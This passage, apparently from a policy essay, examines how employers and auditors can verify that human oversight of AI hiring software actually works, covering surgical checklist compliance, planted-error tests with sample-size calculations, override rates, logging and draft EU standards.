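The fourth premise is an empirical claim, and the best evidence for it comes from surgery. Many hospitals use a safety checklist with a briefing before the operation, a pause before the first incision, and a debriefing at the end. *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (Facey, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports on 185 hours of observation covering 51 operations at a large Canadian hospital. Nurses there often ticked every box on the compliance form before the team made the first incision. The debriefing rarely took place, but its box was ticked on every form that nurses showed the researchers.

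The nurses, who weren't lazy or dishonest by nature, were under pressure to answer "yes". The hospital had to report the percentage of operations in which teams used the checklist, and its public funding depended partly on this figure, which nobody audited. If a nurse left a box empty, the software might send her an error notice weeks later, when she could no longer remember the operation. She could in principle answer "no", but most nurses didn't think this was a realistic option, and one wrote that staff could not complete a chart without answering "yes". A form that accepts only one answer gives no information about what happened.

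Facey and colleagues studied a single hospital and didn't try to measure how common the practice is elsewhere, but other hospitals have also had a gap between reports and practice. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) describes how hospitals in the state reported using checklists as standard practice, while a statewide survey found that use was inconsistent. Ten hospitals then had trained staff watch operations and record which steps the teams carried out. The 854 observations they submitted were far more informative than another round of reports would have been.

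The checklist can be valuable. Shin cites a study of 7,688 patients in eight hospitals around the world, in which the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and the death rate from 1.5% to 0.8% after the hospitals introduced it. But the benefit comes from carrying out the checks, and the ticks on a form don't show whether anyone did. A reader who knows the study's results may therefore be misled by a fully ticked form into concluding that patients are safer.

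Compliance questions about AI can also produce answers that are hard to verify. Punzi and colleagues list questions to help companies apply the Act to recruitment software. One is whether overseers have adequate training to recognise the risks. Almost any company will answer yes, and most will believe it. Another is what information the overseer receives in each case, and an inspector can compare that answer with what appears on the overseer's screen. The list is meant as guidance, not as a test, but a company that wanted credible answers could start by replacing questions about whether training is adequate with questions about what overseers are shown.

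An honest statement can also become false later. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, observes that people's ability to oversee a system doesn't show in the system's output and declines precisely when the system is good, because they then get little practice at correcting it. Suppose the employer truthfully declares in January that its recruiters can spot bad rankings. By December they may have lost the skill, which would make the declaration on file false.

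This evidence doesn't show what share of self-assessments are empty. Researchers tend to study cases where they suspect a problem, and a paper about a hospital with accurate forms is less interesting. The evidence therefore supports the word "often" in the fourth premise fairly well for unaudited statements that have consequences for the person making them, but less well for self-assessments in general.

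### Honest experts and expensive promises

Some people tell the truth about their own work. Suppose an experienced recruiter has no bonus at stake and a habit of reporting problems. If she says all is well in 95% of working cases and only 30% of failing ones, her saying so lowers the estimated chance of failure in the earlier example from 20% to about 7%. Her report is less informative than the test but far more informative than the employers' reports, and it costs almost nothing.

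The employer still has to know that she is this kind of person. Employers usually find out by comparing an expert's past statements with what happened, so somebody must have checked some of those statements. Once she has a good record, the employer can rely on her between checks. A sincere expert can also be wrong about her own understanding, so the checks should cover her judgement as well as her honesty.

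Liability can make a provider's statements informative even to a customer who doesn't know the provider. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, analyses a provider that promises to pay the customer if human oversight fails. A provider whose oversight is bad would expect to pay often, so it has a reason not to make the promise. Willingness to make the promise is therefore some evidence of good oversight, which a brochure doesn't provide.

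However, the promised sum must be large enough to compensate the customer even though some failures will go unproven. If the customer can prove only half of them, the provider has to promise at least twice the loss. The provider must also have the money, and a court must be willing to enforce the sum. English courts, for example, refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. Bauer argues that a customer's interest in real human oversight could justify a higher sum, but knows of no court that has accepted this argument.

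AI can make the first condition harder to meet. If the customer checks the software with a tool built on the same underlying model, the tool may share the software's mistakes. If this hides a fifth of the failures that the customer could otherwise have proved, the share of all failures the customer can prove falls from 50% to 40%, and the promised sum has to be at least two and a half times the loss. Insurers also introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, which have made it harder for a small provider to promise large sums credibly.

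Bauer goes too far in saying that a provider can certify its oversight only through such a promise, because the provider could also let an outsider test whether overseers catch errors. But the analysis shows that the third premise shouldn't rule out all self-assessments, because an employer can reasonably learn something from a provider that has a lot to lose by being wrong.

A promise of compensation doesn't remove the need for verifiable information, because the provider pays only if someone can prove the failure. If nobody can, the promise costs the provider nothing and is no more credible than an unbacked claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, makes proof easier through duties to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumptions that a product was defective. It will help a patient injured by a faulty device more than a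 rejected applicant, since it covers harms such as injury and property damage, not discrimination as such. The promise also concerns how well oversight works in general, but the recruiter has to know whether the list in front of her is faulty, and she can't learn that from a contract.

### Judgements with no agreed answer

Sometimes there is no agreed standard to check against. People can agree on whether a patient died, but they disagree on what makes a hiring process fair. Laux warns that evidence about safeguarding fundamental rights depends on prior agreement about what a good outcome is, and that written justifications can create an illusion of certainty about values. For example, an employer might verify precisely that it met its target for selection rates even though the target was wrong.

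Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, gives the example of hiring software that recommends people from every group at the same rate, while applicants have no way to correct mistakes about themselves. No log can show whether this process is fair, because that depends on how much weight one gives to the outcome and how much to the procedure.

Part of the reply is that many disputes about fairness are also disputes about facts. Two people with different views of fairness can still agree on how many women applied, how many the employer invited, and whether a recruiter opened the low-ranked CVs. Janssen leaves fairness out of the proposed standard for evidence for a different reason: fairness concerns a pattern across many decisions, not a particular event. That makes fairness harder to check from one applicant's file, but not from a year of results.

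In the rest of their reply, Li and colleagues distinguish checking whether a system meets a standard from deciding what the standard should be. Someone with the right to decide has to set the standard and answer for it, and the researchers concede that their framework can't show whether that standard is legitimate. In hiring, the employer may set some standards, but discrimination law sets others, and courts ultimately decide what that law means.

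The objection therefore holds against a broad version of the conclusion. Independent information can show whether an employer met a stated standard of fairness, but not whether the standard is right. An overseer still has to judge that and give her reasons, which others can dispute even if they can't verify them. The employer may also pay attention only to what it can count. If recruiters have to document selection rates but not their doubts about the selection criteria, they will probably spend less time on the doubts.

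### Institutionalised distrust and the checkers

If an employer's word isn't enough, the word of the auditor who checks it may not be enough either, because an auditor who says it inspected carefully is also describing its own work. A second auditor could check the first, but then someone would have to check the second.

Laux approaches this problem through political theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka described a paradox of democracy, in which people can trust their institutions because distrust is built into them. Elections, independent courts and the separation of powers all guard against the possibility that the people in charge may be incompetent or corrupt. Laux calls the same approach to AI "institutionalised distrust" and derives six principles from it. The examples in the table apply these principles to the ranking software.

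| Principle | Possible application |
|---|---|
| Justification | The employer presents evidence that its oversight works before it relies on the software |
| Periodical mandates | Auditors rotate, so none of them depends on repeat business from one company |
| Collective decisions | Several people with different backgrounds review disputed rejections |
| Limited competence of institutions | No single auditor or authority has all the power, and others can challenge its findings |
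| Justiciability and accountability | Rejected applicants can complain or appeal |
| Transparency | The employer publishes how its oversight works and how well its overseers perform |

Laux developed the principles mainly for public institutions but thinks they can also be useful in private companies. They have drawbacks. An auditor who changes clients every two years is harder to capture but has less time to learn how a complicated system works. A group can correct its members' mistakes or amplify them, depending on how it makes decisions. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses a similar phrase, "structured distrust", for oversight that builds verification and challenge into every stage of a system's life.

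Checks can be useful without being perfect, as the earlier figures show, even though whoever does the last check can also be doubted. Suppose one auditor in ten passes every employer without looking, and the others carry out the test properly. Failing employers then pass 19% of the time instead of 10%. The chance that an employer that passed is actually failing rises to 4.7%, from 2.6% when every auditor tests properly, but this is still much lower than the 19.3% after a self-assessment. If half the auditors pass everyone, it rises to 12.4%. The objection therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that a badly captured audit market could lose much of the benefit.

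A further layer of checking is worthwhile only if it adds something the layer below lacks. A second auditor who only reads the first auditor's report has no new evidence. In the forum discussion that Phiri started, Remy Wehrung suggests that AI agents could monitor human oversight at a scale people can't manage. They might well help find missing records or suspiciously fast approvals. But Mototsugu Shiraki replies that they can't supply the reasons behind a decision if nobody recorded them. An applicant who knows her own career may be a better check on the ranking than a second auditor or an AI agent, because she has information that the employer and its software lack.

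Auditing also depends on other institutions. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that auditing works better if employees can safely report wrongdoing, companies have to make claims specific enough to check, and the law is clear about who is liable. For example, a whistleblower may know that the company chose easy cases for its trial, which an auditor might never learn from the results.

### Verified facts that nobody uses

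An employer can have accurate, independently checked selection rates that no manager reads. Janssen accepts that a well-structured record can still be incomplete or false, and that the people who receive it may be incompetent or act too late. Li and colleagues add that a person who signs off a decision needs time and the power to act as well as evidence.

This doesn't contradict the argument, which claims that verifiable information is necessary for effective oversight, not that it is sufficient. Such information helps secure epistemic access, only one of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set.

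The objection does hold against collecting evidence for its own sake. Audits and detailed logs cost money the employer could spend on a second recruiter, and reading them takes time away from applicants' CVs. It makes sense to start with the decisions someone may have to make, such as whether to suspend the software, and work out which facts would change them. A verified selection rate is worth having if a low figure would lead a named person to investigate and that person has the authority to stop using the system.

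## Testing whether oversight works

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check whether people can effectively oversee a system. An auditor can go through a checklist, or researchers can run an empirical test, counting the errors that overseers catch while working with the system. Other methods lie between these two.

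Their sample checklist items follow Article 14 closely. They cover whether the overseer knows about her tendency to trust AI outputs too much, whether she has had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. An auditor can check all three in an afternoon. Checking for a stop button can reveal a real defect, but a recruiter who approves everything may still pass the other two checks. An auditor could add items on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, but it isn't obvious when the list would be complete, and a longer list still wouldn't show whether anyone catches errors.

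An empirical test shows whether oversight works, but it costs much more. It needs people trained in psychology or in how humans use computers, and the results from one workplace may not apply to another. Supervising a self-driving car takes hours of sustained attention, whereas supervising a hiring system may call for ethical judgement. It is also unclear whether to repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

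Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running a test when the checklist gives no clear result. However, a clear result can still be wrong, as it was with the fully ticked surgical forms. It would be better to use the checklist to find obvious defects, such as a missing button, and then test the systems that pass.

### Planted errors

The most direct test is to give the overseer outputs that the tester knows are wrong. AESIA's guide to Article 14, last revised in December 2025, recommends this to counter automation bias. The provider builds a "forced error" mode into the system, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. In the guide's insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the mistake, mark it and enter the correct dose. In another example, a program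 proposes a welfare payment that doesn't fit the family's income and needs.

Suppose the software company plants 59 wrong scores and the recruiter catches all of them. If she missed 5% of such errors on average, her chance of catching all 59 would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%.

The chance would be even smaller with a higher miss rate, so the company can say with 95% confidence that her miss rate for such errors is below 5%. Catching 58 out of 58 would fall just short, because 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051. To show with the same confidence that her miss rate is below *m*, she has to catch at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*) errors without a miss.

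| Miss rate the company wants to rule out | Planted errors she must catch without a miss |
|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 |
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |

If she misses one of the 59, the company can claim only that her miss rate is below about 8%. To allow one miss and still support the 5% claim, the company would need to plant 93 errors. It has to choose the number beforehand, because if it keeps adding errors until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

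The calculation assumes that the planted errors resemble real ones. A lapsed nursing registration is easy to plant and fairly easy to catch. Nobody would have planted the career-break fault before discovering it, so a recruiter could pass the test and still miss that fault every day. The system's past mistakes are a better source of errors to plant than the tester's imagination, but testers can use only the mistakes somebody noticed. Faults that show up only across many applicants are even harder to test. Lowering the scores of everyone with a career break on one list counts as a single planted error, so planting 59 such errors would take 59 lists.

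The recruiter also must not be able to tell which errors are planted. In a test session she knows that someone is checking her work, so she will probably read more carefully than usual, and the result may overstate how well she performs day to day. Planting errors in live work would avoid this, but AESIA wants forced errors only in test environments, because in live use they could lead to real mistakes. That restriction is clearly right for insulin, but in hiring the company could insert invented applicants into real lists and have the software remove them before anyone sends an invitation. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards.

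A recruiter who rejects every score would also catch 59 errors out of 59, so the test has to include correct outputs. If 5% of the system's real outputs are wrong, a realistic test with 59 errors contains 1,180 outputs and takes almost 20 hours at one minute per output. If every output is either right or wrong, a recruiter does more harm than good once she overrides more than 59 of the 1,121 correct ones. A test in which half the outputs were wrong would take only about two hours, but the recruiter would soon learn to expect errors, and people are better at catching failures when failures are common.

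Finally, the result applies to the people who took the test. If ten recruiters check about six planted errors each and catch them all, their average miss rate is probably low. But a recruiter who misses one error in five has a 26% chance of catching all six, so the team could easily get a perfect score even if it included one such recruiter.

### Comparing two screens

The company can test whether a design helps by randomly assigning recruiters to two versions of the screen and planting the same errors in both. One version might show only the score, while the other also shows the text that the software extracted from each CV. With enough recruiters, a large difference in errors caught is then unlikely to be due to the people rather than the screens. Langer and colleagues suggest such experiments for choosing between ways of explaining an output. Because the company knows the right answers,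 it can also calculate how many errors the software would have made with no overseer. The Swedish breast-screening trial lacked that comparison.

A small trial can miss a real difference between two screens. Suppose recruiters catch 60% of errors with the first screen and 75% with the second. The company needs about 150 planted errors per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. It needs more if each recruiter checks many of them, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. A trial with 20 errors per screen would probably find no significant difference, and the company might wrongly conclude that the cheaper screen is just as good.

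The better screen may still be inadequate. In this example it lets a quarter of the errors through, and a one-morning experiment can't show whether recruiters will still read the extracted text after six months. Langer and colleagues think reliable conclusions often require several studies, and that oversight requirements may have to draw on meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies.

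They also warn about after-the-fact justifications, since a company can present almost any design as the best possible one. A simple protection is for the company to write down, before the trial begins, which errors it will plant, how it will count the answers and what result would count as failure. An authority could then compare this plan with the report.

### Checking real decisions again

Planted errors don't show how often recruiters miss the software's real mistakes. To estimate that, the employer can have a second person review a random sample of past decisions. As in face matching, this reviewer should see neither the score nor the first recruiter's choice.

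The sample has to include scores that the recruiter accepted, because the missed errors are among them. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the overseer who caught 30 of 50 errors and wrongly overrode 95 correct outputs accepted 875 outputs, 20 of which were wrong. A random sample of 100 accepted outputs would contain about two errors on average, and has roughly a 9% chance of containing none. An employer that finds no errors in a small sample can't assume that the recruiter caught them all.

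In hiring, the reviewer may disagree with the first recruiter without either being wrong. Before trusting the results, the employer should have two reviewers assess the same CVs and see how often they disagree. If they disagree on 15% of the CVs, they can't reliably measure an error rate of 2%. Even when they agree, it may be because they share a prejudice. Job performance could serve as an outside check, but only for the people the employer hired, so it can't show whether the software was wrong to rank a rejected applicant 212th.

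Later review can test oversight but only partly replace it. The EDPS considers oversight during operation potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. An employer that reviews its decisions every three months may find unfair rejections only after the posts are filled.

### Override rates and review times

Most employers would not need a trial to calculate how often recruiters override the software. In its compliance guide, Standard Intelligence calls this rate the critical measure of human oversight in operation, and recommends investigating if it stays below 2% to 3% in a field where the system is imperfect. Recruiters might be approving scores without reading them, they might lack the confidence to disagree, or the interface might make overriding awkward.

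The system may also just be accurate. The table shows four overseers who each check 1,000 outputs, again assuming that overriding a wrong output always corrects it.

| Overseer | Wrong outputs | Override rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect overseer of a very good system | 10 | 1% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Passive overseer | 50 | 1% | 10 | 0 | 40 |
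| Careful overseer | 50 | 5% | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Overrides every tenth output without reading | 50 | 10% | 5 | 95 | 140 |

The 2% to 3% rule would flag both the perfect overseer and the passive one, but miss the last overseer, who does the most damage. Investigating a low rate is still sensible, as long as the employer doesn't treat the rate as proof. If the employer sets a minimum rate instead, recruiters can reach it by swapping applicants with nearly equal scores.

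The employer can learn more from differences in the override rate than from its level. If it assigns applications at random, the software is about equally good for each recruiter. So if one recruiter overrides 1% of scores and another overrides 12%, at least one of them is probably making many mistakes. If the rate rises suddenly after a software update, the employer has reason to check the software before blaming the recruiters.

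If a recruiter gets through forty CVs in a minute, the review times prove that she didn't read them carefully. Long review times don't prove careful review, because she may have left a CV open while away from her screen. A short review can also be adequate. For example, a recruiter can reject an applicant for a nursing post within seconds if the applicant has no registration. A fixed minimum of, say, one minute per CV would make her wait without improving the review.

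### What a log can prove

Override rates and review times come from logs, so what can be learned later depends on the quality of those logs. AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the action the person finally took. This is enough to calculate an override rate, but it doesn't show what information the overseer was shown.

Janssen wants records to classify events in legal terms and show the relations between them, and bases this on a criterion of "evidentiary adequacy". A record is adequate for answering a yes-or-no question about an event only if some procedure would recover the correct answer from it. The relevant relation may be who had authority, where information came from or how long a permission was valid.

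An ordinary log cannot show whether a human was able to intervene in a decision. Suppose two employers' software sent a rejection at the same moment. The logs would look identical even if a recruiter at the first employer had an hour to object, while the only person with permission to object at the second was on holiday. The table applies three of Janssen's questions to hiring, including whether a human was able to intervene.

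| Question | What an ordinary log shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Could a human have intervened? | The software sent the rejection at 14:02 | Who had the authority to stop it, and how long she had |
| Was the recruiter's authority valid when she used it? | Her account changed a score | Whether the employer had given her this authority, what it covered and whether anyone had withdrawn it |
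| Did a disability that an applicant disclosed for scheduling reach the ranking? | One program read the request and another ranked the applicants | Whether any of the data that the second program used came from the first |

A log can therefore meet at least part of Article 12's duty to record events and still be useless as evidence that oversight was possible. Janssen doesn't claim that the Act requires any particular format.

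The argument about relations is hard to dispute, though a little obvious, since nobody can answer a question from a record that lacks the relevant facts. The employer may also have those facts elsewhere, for example in a staff rota and a dated list of permissions. The need for legal categories is less certain, because an expert who reads "email to applicant: rejected" hardly needs a label to know what happened. Janssen's planned experiment would help settle this by giving one panel records with relations but no legal categories. If that panel did as well as the one given both, the categories would be unnecessary. Janssen also predicts that collecting more logs of the same kind will add less and less, which seems right, since more timestamps still wouldn't show who was on holiday.

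A record of what the overseer's screen displayed can help explain an error she missed. If the screen showed six months of experience next to a CV that listed six years, she had the chance to notice the mismatch. If it showed only a score, the fault lies in the design, and more training won't help. But the record can make oversight look better than it was, because she may not have read everything on the screen. Eye tracking would give a better indication of what she read, but few employers could justify it outside a laboratory.

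### The draft standards on oversight and logging

A harmonised standard could make some of these methods common practice. Langer and colleagues argue that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3. They originally planned to cover logging, transparency and oversight in a single document, and VDE still described it that way in February 2026. In March, the Serbian standards institute registered a separate third part on transparency and human oversight (ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026)). The version the German institute DIN published on 7 August covers only human oversight. Its public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies collect comments and vote, ran in Germany until 7 October.

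The draft's table of contents, which DIN published, divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other headings cover the time available to react, overloaded overseers, training material, and the functions for intervening. The section on remote biometric identification includes headings on reviewers' competence and independence and on technical measures to prevent unreviewed identifications. The headings don't show how strict the draft is.

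One heading is "Testing for automation bias". Awareness has its own heading just before it, so the drafters evidently see awareness and testing as separate matters. The clause on testing fits on one page, so it is unlikely to contain a detailed test procedure. A provider may well have to decide how many errors to plant and how many missed errors to accept.

According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which in the Act's terms are mainly providers. It has a section on measures that deployers carry out, but is unlikely to explain in detail how an employer should test its own recruiters. A parallel international draft, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), offers guidance on human oversight, but it is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

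The logging standard is slightly ahead, having entered its enquiry on 28 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026). The draft, *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 1: Logging*, has headings on continually reassessing which events to log, the privacy of logs, and events that help deployers monitor a system. The only heading about the people who review outputs is in the section on biometric identification, as in Article 12. Providers of ranking software who want to record who overrode a score may therefore have to log more than the minimum.

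No result of the enquiry on human oversight seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The first finished standard, on quality management, gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

The enquiry on this standard began on 30 October 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft won too little support, both by number of countries and by population, and drew 1,288 comments. The drafters reviewed the comments and put the standard to a formal vote (CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*), and it appeared about a year after the enquiry began. At the same pace, the oversight standard would be ready around August 2027, less than four months before Article 14 applies to hiring software.

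The oversight standard could be finished sooner. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a temporary measure that allows them to skip the formal vote on AI standards after a successful enquiry (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). Comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version. If this happened with the oversight standard, a criticism that its test for automation bias was too weak might not change the version providers use first.

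Outsiders have trouble following this work. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the oversight draft, which matters little to a large software company but will deter most rejected applicants. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman called for more openness after investigating a complaint about how the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability in adopting these standards. She found no maladministration, according to the case record published with the Commission's reply.

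### Cost, small firms and the reviewers' privacy

Langer and colleagues worry that uncertainty about compliance will be hardest on small businesses, which can't afford a compliance department and may avoid AI altogether. Running a full trial at every employer would make this worse. But the software company sells the same screen to all its customers, so it could run one large trial with recruiters from several of them and share the results. Each employer would then need only a short check that its own recruiters do roughly as well.

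The forced error mode that AESIA recommends would make this check easier, because the employer wouldn't have to invent the errors. If the employer plants 14 errors at a realistic rate of 5%, a recruiter has to check 280 outputs, which takes less than five hours at a minute each. Catching all 14 shows only that her miss rate is below 20%. But someone who misses half of all errors has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of catching all 14, so even this small test would expose a recruiter who approves almost everything.

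Repeating the test after every update would be excessive for software that changes monthly. The company can instead run a fixed set of CVs through each new version, which takes no recruiter's time, and repeat the human test only if the scores or the screen have changed noticeably. New recruiters should take the short test before they oversee real applications. A system whose errors could injure someone would need more than 14 planted errors, and the higher cost is easier to justify.

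These methods also require the employer to monitor its overseers. A record of how long each recruiter spent on each CV and which errors she missed is personal data under the GDPR, and could be used in decisions about her pay or job. If the employer uses an AI system to evaluate recruiters' performance from these records, that system may also be high-risk under point 4(b) of Annex III, in which case it would need human oversight too.

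Employers can limit the intrusion by telling recruiters that they will be tested without revealing which errors are planted. They can also keep individual results out of annual reviews, delete detailed records once they have the totals, and send the software company only combined figures. In a team of two, however, each recruiter can work out the other's result from the total.

The results would also be less reliable if employers used them to punish people. Recruiters who fear for their jobs may warn each other about planted errors, or override anything doubtful to be safe. The EDPS recommends that organisations give overseers fair working conditions and enough time for review. If a recruiter with nine seconds per applicant misses 40% of the planted errors, the employer should first give her more time and then test her again.
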